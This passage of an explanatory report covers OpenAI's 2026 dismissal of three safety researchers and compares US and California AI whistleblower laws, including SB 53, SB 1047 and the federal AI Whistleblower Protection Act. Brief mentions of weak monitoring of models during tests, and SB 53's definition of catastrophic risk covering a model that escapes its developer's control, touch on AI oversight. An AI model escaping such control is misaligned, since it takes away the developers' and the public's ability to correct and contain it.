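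OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

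The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also described colleagues as "afraid to speak". Each gave a different account of why OpenAI had fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it, but it never did. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

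A further explanation appeared later in the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are a common privacy habit, but they make it impossible to check afterwards what someone shared. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

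Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three sent and what OpenAI had authorised. If they did disclose secrets without permission, OpenAI could dismiss them without breaking any promise in its policy, which lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The policy's protection for outside reports would not cover conversations with METR and Redwood, because they are not government authorities. The 2024 signatories had wanted employees to be able to safely approach an independent expert organisation as well. If OpenAI had agreed to that, the three might have had a stronger case.

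In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah took the researchers' side, noting that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord supporting outside evaluators. They are not neutral, since Koch leads AIWI and all three campaign for or assist whistleblowers. But they are right that the timing would worry any employee whose work involves talking to an evaluator. OpenAI answered that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", much the same concern that Achiam had raised in 2024.

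Since then, criticising OpenAI seems to have become less of a risk to vested equity. The three criticised the company by name within about a week of the news, and in the published accounts neither side mentions a threat to their vested equity. Kokotajlo had expected to give up his equity for the same freedom. The three still lost their jobs, and the May 2024 memo offered no protection against that.

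On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing the New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The answer they got was that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. This case may be a better test of the company's internal channels, since weak monitoring is a safety concern that OpenAI's policy invites staff to raise. If the report is accurate, these employees raised it with the right people and failed to change the decision, and the policy gave them no protection for telling the public.

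The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply from OpenAI has become public. Lessig has no known role in the researchers' case.

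## Which whistleblower laws followed, and would they have protected these employees?

In 2024, OpenAI's employees in California were already covered by a fairly strong whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Employees can report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the section does not cover contractors or dangers that break no law.

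Federal law added little, since Congress had passed no whistleblower law for AI. Congress has tended to protect private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Railway workers, for example, are protected when they report hazardous conditions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

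Suppose an engineer at OpenAI in California believes the company released a model after inadequate safety tests, although it broke no law. She tells her manager, then a government office, and finally a newspaper. If OpenAI fired her at any stage, section 1102.5 would not help her. She could argue that firing her violated public policy, an argument that judges sometimes accept even when no statute applies. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that even a lawyer would find it hard to predict the outcome.

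### California's two bills

SB 1047, the bill Lessig defended in The Nation, would have helped her at the second stage. It protected employees who told California's attorney general or labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the developer had broken no law. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The bill also required an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company. It did not protect disclosures to the press.

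Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to its whistleblower clauses. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended whistleblower protections and cited the open letter in their report.

The legislature tried again with SB 53, which passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that the law helps employees in two ways.

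The first is indirect. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and each violation of the framework can cost it up to $1 million. The rushed tests in Hilton's example would have broken no law in 2024. If OpenAI now skipped tests that its published framework required, it would break California law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it to a manager or the government.

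This may be the most useful change for people in Hilton's position, although few companies have to comply. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one, OpenAI. A covered developer also writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

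If OpenAI followed its framework and the tests were still inadequate, the engineer would need the other part of SB 53, which protects warnings about lawful dangers. To qualify, she must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things:

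- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If she meets these conditions, the law protects her when she reports to her manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. If OpenAI fires her anyway, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her regardless. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from reporting.

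The definition excludes some serious dangers. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which a company releases a model that the company's own testers could persuade to plan and execute cyberattacks, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The catastrophic-risk clause probably would not protect an employee who reported this, because the damage is far below $1 billion and a person might be directing the attacks. LawAI also points out that separate incidents are not counted together, even if one model causes them all.

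An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers but set the threshold at 100 people. Legislators lowered the threshold and removed contractors from coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong for a law that makes safety frameworks binding, but it fairly describes the protection contractors get.

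### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

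The engineer would probably be protected for telling her manager and for going to a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. Telling her manager first might also strengthen her case, since the bill concerns the company's failure to respond to a danger, and the manager's reaction would be evidence of that.

If OpenAI fired an employee for whistleblowing, she could file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. OpenAI could not use a contract to take away these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

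None of these measures protects her when she goes to the newspaper:

| Measure | Status | Tells her manager | Tells a government office | Tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Anonymous channel only | Protected if she feared critical harm | Not protected |
| SB 53 | In force | Protected if she is a covered employee and fears a catastrophe as defined | Protected on the same conditions | Not protected |
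| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |

None of these measures includes the letter's fourth principle, which would protect people who publish confidential information after other channels fail, and they only partly cover the first. The federal bill would stop OpenAI from using a non-disparagement agreement against someone who went to a regulator, but would not stop it from asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it in public.

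Kokotajlo might have gained little from the federal bill. It bans retaliation against people for making a protected report, whereas OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign an agreement. He had raised safety concerns with Altman in 2023, but he would have had to show that OpenAI threatened him because of those concerns. The bill would have been more useful to a former colleague who had signed and later wanted to talk to Congress, because OpenAI could not have enforced the agreement to stop them.

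### How far should protection go?

Critics of SB 53 mostly object to its threshold. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it, while New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person. An employee who has just seen a worrying test result can rarely estimate how many people might die. The "substantial and specific danger" standard avoids this problem, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have used it for decades without having to show that a catastrophe was coming.

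When courts apply the federal test to federal employees, they consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Bullock and Arnold expect that the test would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A report that a released model was inadequately tested might be protected, particularly if the engineer could name a dangerous capability that the tests had missed. A general fear that more advanced systems will one day escape human control might not be, although loss of control was one of the dangers that the letter's signatories wanted to discuss.

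Most of the OpenAI signatories had already left the company. The federal bill explicitly covers former employees, while SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention them. The federal bill also protects contractors, but California law generally does not.

The federal bill treats whoever pays a person for their work as the employer, so outside testers employed by an evaluation group such as METR would seem to have protection against METR, but not against an AI company that cut off their access to its models. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, list contracted evaluators among the people the bill could leave unprotected. They also list employees who report breaches of state AI laws, because the bill's definition of a violation covers only federal law.

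The main argument for narrower protection concerns trade secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring someone who knew them, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it, which resembles Achiam's objection to the letter. LawAI sees some advantage in SB 53's focus on staff who work on these risks, because their reports are likely to be better informed.

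These are good reasons to control who receives a report, but weaker reasons to set a high threshold of danger, because an official can keep a secret equally well whether the risk is to 40 people or 60. California already exempts these reports from its public records law and tells the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing a report.

Existing trade-secret law could still put the engineer at legal risk. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not extend that immunity. OpenAI could argue that the engineer acted unlawfully if she gave an agency trade secrets about a danger that broke no law. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat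 much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could easily settle the question in the bill's text.

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues named three gaps in the federal proposals. One is that the proposals make a silencing agreement unenforceable but don't punish the company for using it. A March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that such agreements discourage people even when a court would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 already makes imposing such an agreement an offence in itself, and one company paid an $18 million penalty under it. California's SB 53 goes part of the way by forbidding developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from giving protected warnings. But LawAI puts the state's penalty for breaking its whistleblower rules at no more than $10,000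 per violation, which would do little to deter OpenAI.

The other two gaps are that the proposals omit unpaid testers and don't expressly forbid companies from taking back vested equity. A court might treat taking back equity as retaliation, or it might decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence to the law forbidding it. That would help someone who lost equity after making a report, but Kokotajlo had made no report to the government when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. A rule like the SEC's would have suited his case better, because OpenAI would have broken it by presenting the agreement.

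Even a protected report may achieve nothing. LawAI found that California's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The engineer could keep her job through the first two stages and still see the model stay on the market. The letter's signatories wanted her to be able to go public in this situation, and European law sometimes allows it.

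### Where Congress stands

As of early December 2026, AI employees have no federal whistleblower law of their own. Grassley's bill had not advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee in May 2025, according to a June 2026 update in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for adding contractors, though the original bill already covered them.

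The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is still unclear whether the final act will include the amendment.

The Great American AI Act is not as far along. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft for public comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues say its whistleblower protections share the strengths of Grassley's bill "to an extent", including protection for reports inside and outside the company. The engineer might therefore have some protection at her first two stages, but the draft could change before anyone introduces it.

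The same draft could weaken the protections California employees already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If OpenAI no longer had a legal duty to follow its safety framework, an employee who reported a breach would be back in Hilton's position. In a letter that linked to the right-to-warn website, whistleblower groups similarly warned that overriding state laws would remove the safety standards whose violation employees could report (Transparency International U.S., 2025).

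In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from leading developers. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

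### What connects these laws to the campaign?

California's effort began before the campaign. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. The campaign's connection to SB 53 is clearer, because the legislature cited the expert report in the law's findings, and that report cited the letter. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) also describes the protections as a response to concerns from employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

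Senator Chuck Grassley sponsored the federal bill, and his office cited his 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements as background to it. When he introduced the bill, Grassley said in a statement archived by Capitol Releases that too many people in AI "feel they're unable to speak up when they see something wrong". Bullock and Arnold wrote that the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that they needed a new law.

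Schatz co-sponsored Grassley's bill, and Trahan helped write the Great American AI Act. Their 2024 letters to Altman make clear that both knew about the campaign, though they might have supported these proposals anyway. Senator Chris Coons gave a broader reason for backing the federal bill, saying he had "long been concerned" that technology companies knew much more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public did (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). No lawmaker attributed the legislation to Lessig's legal work in these statements.
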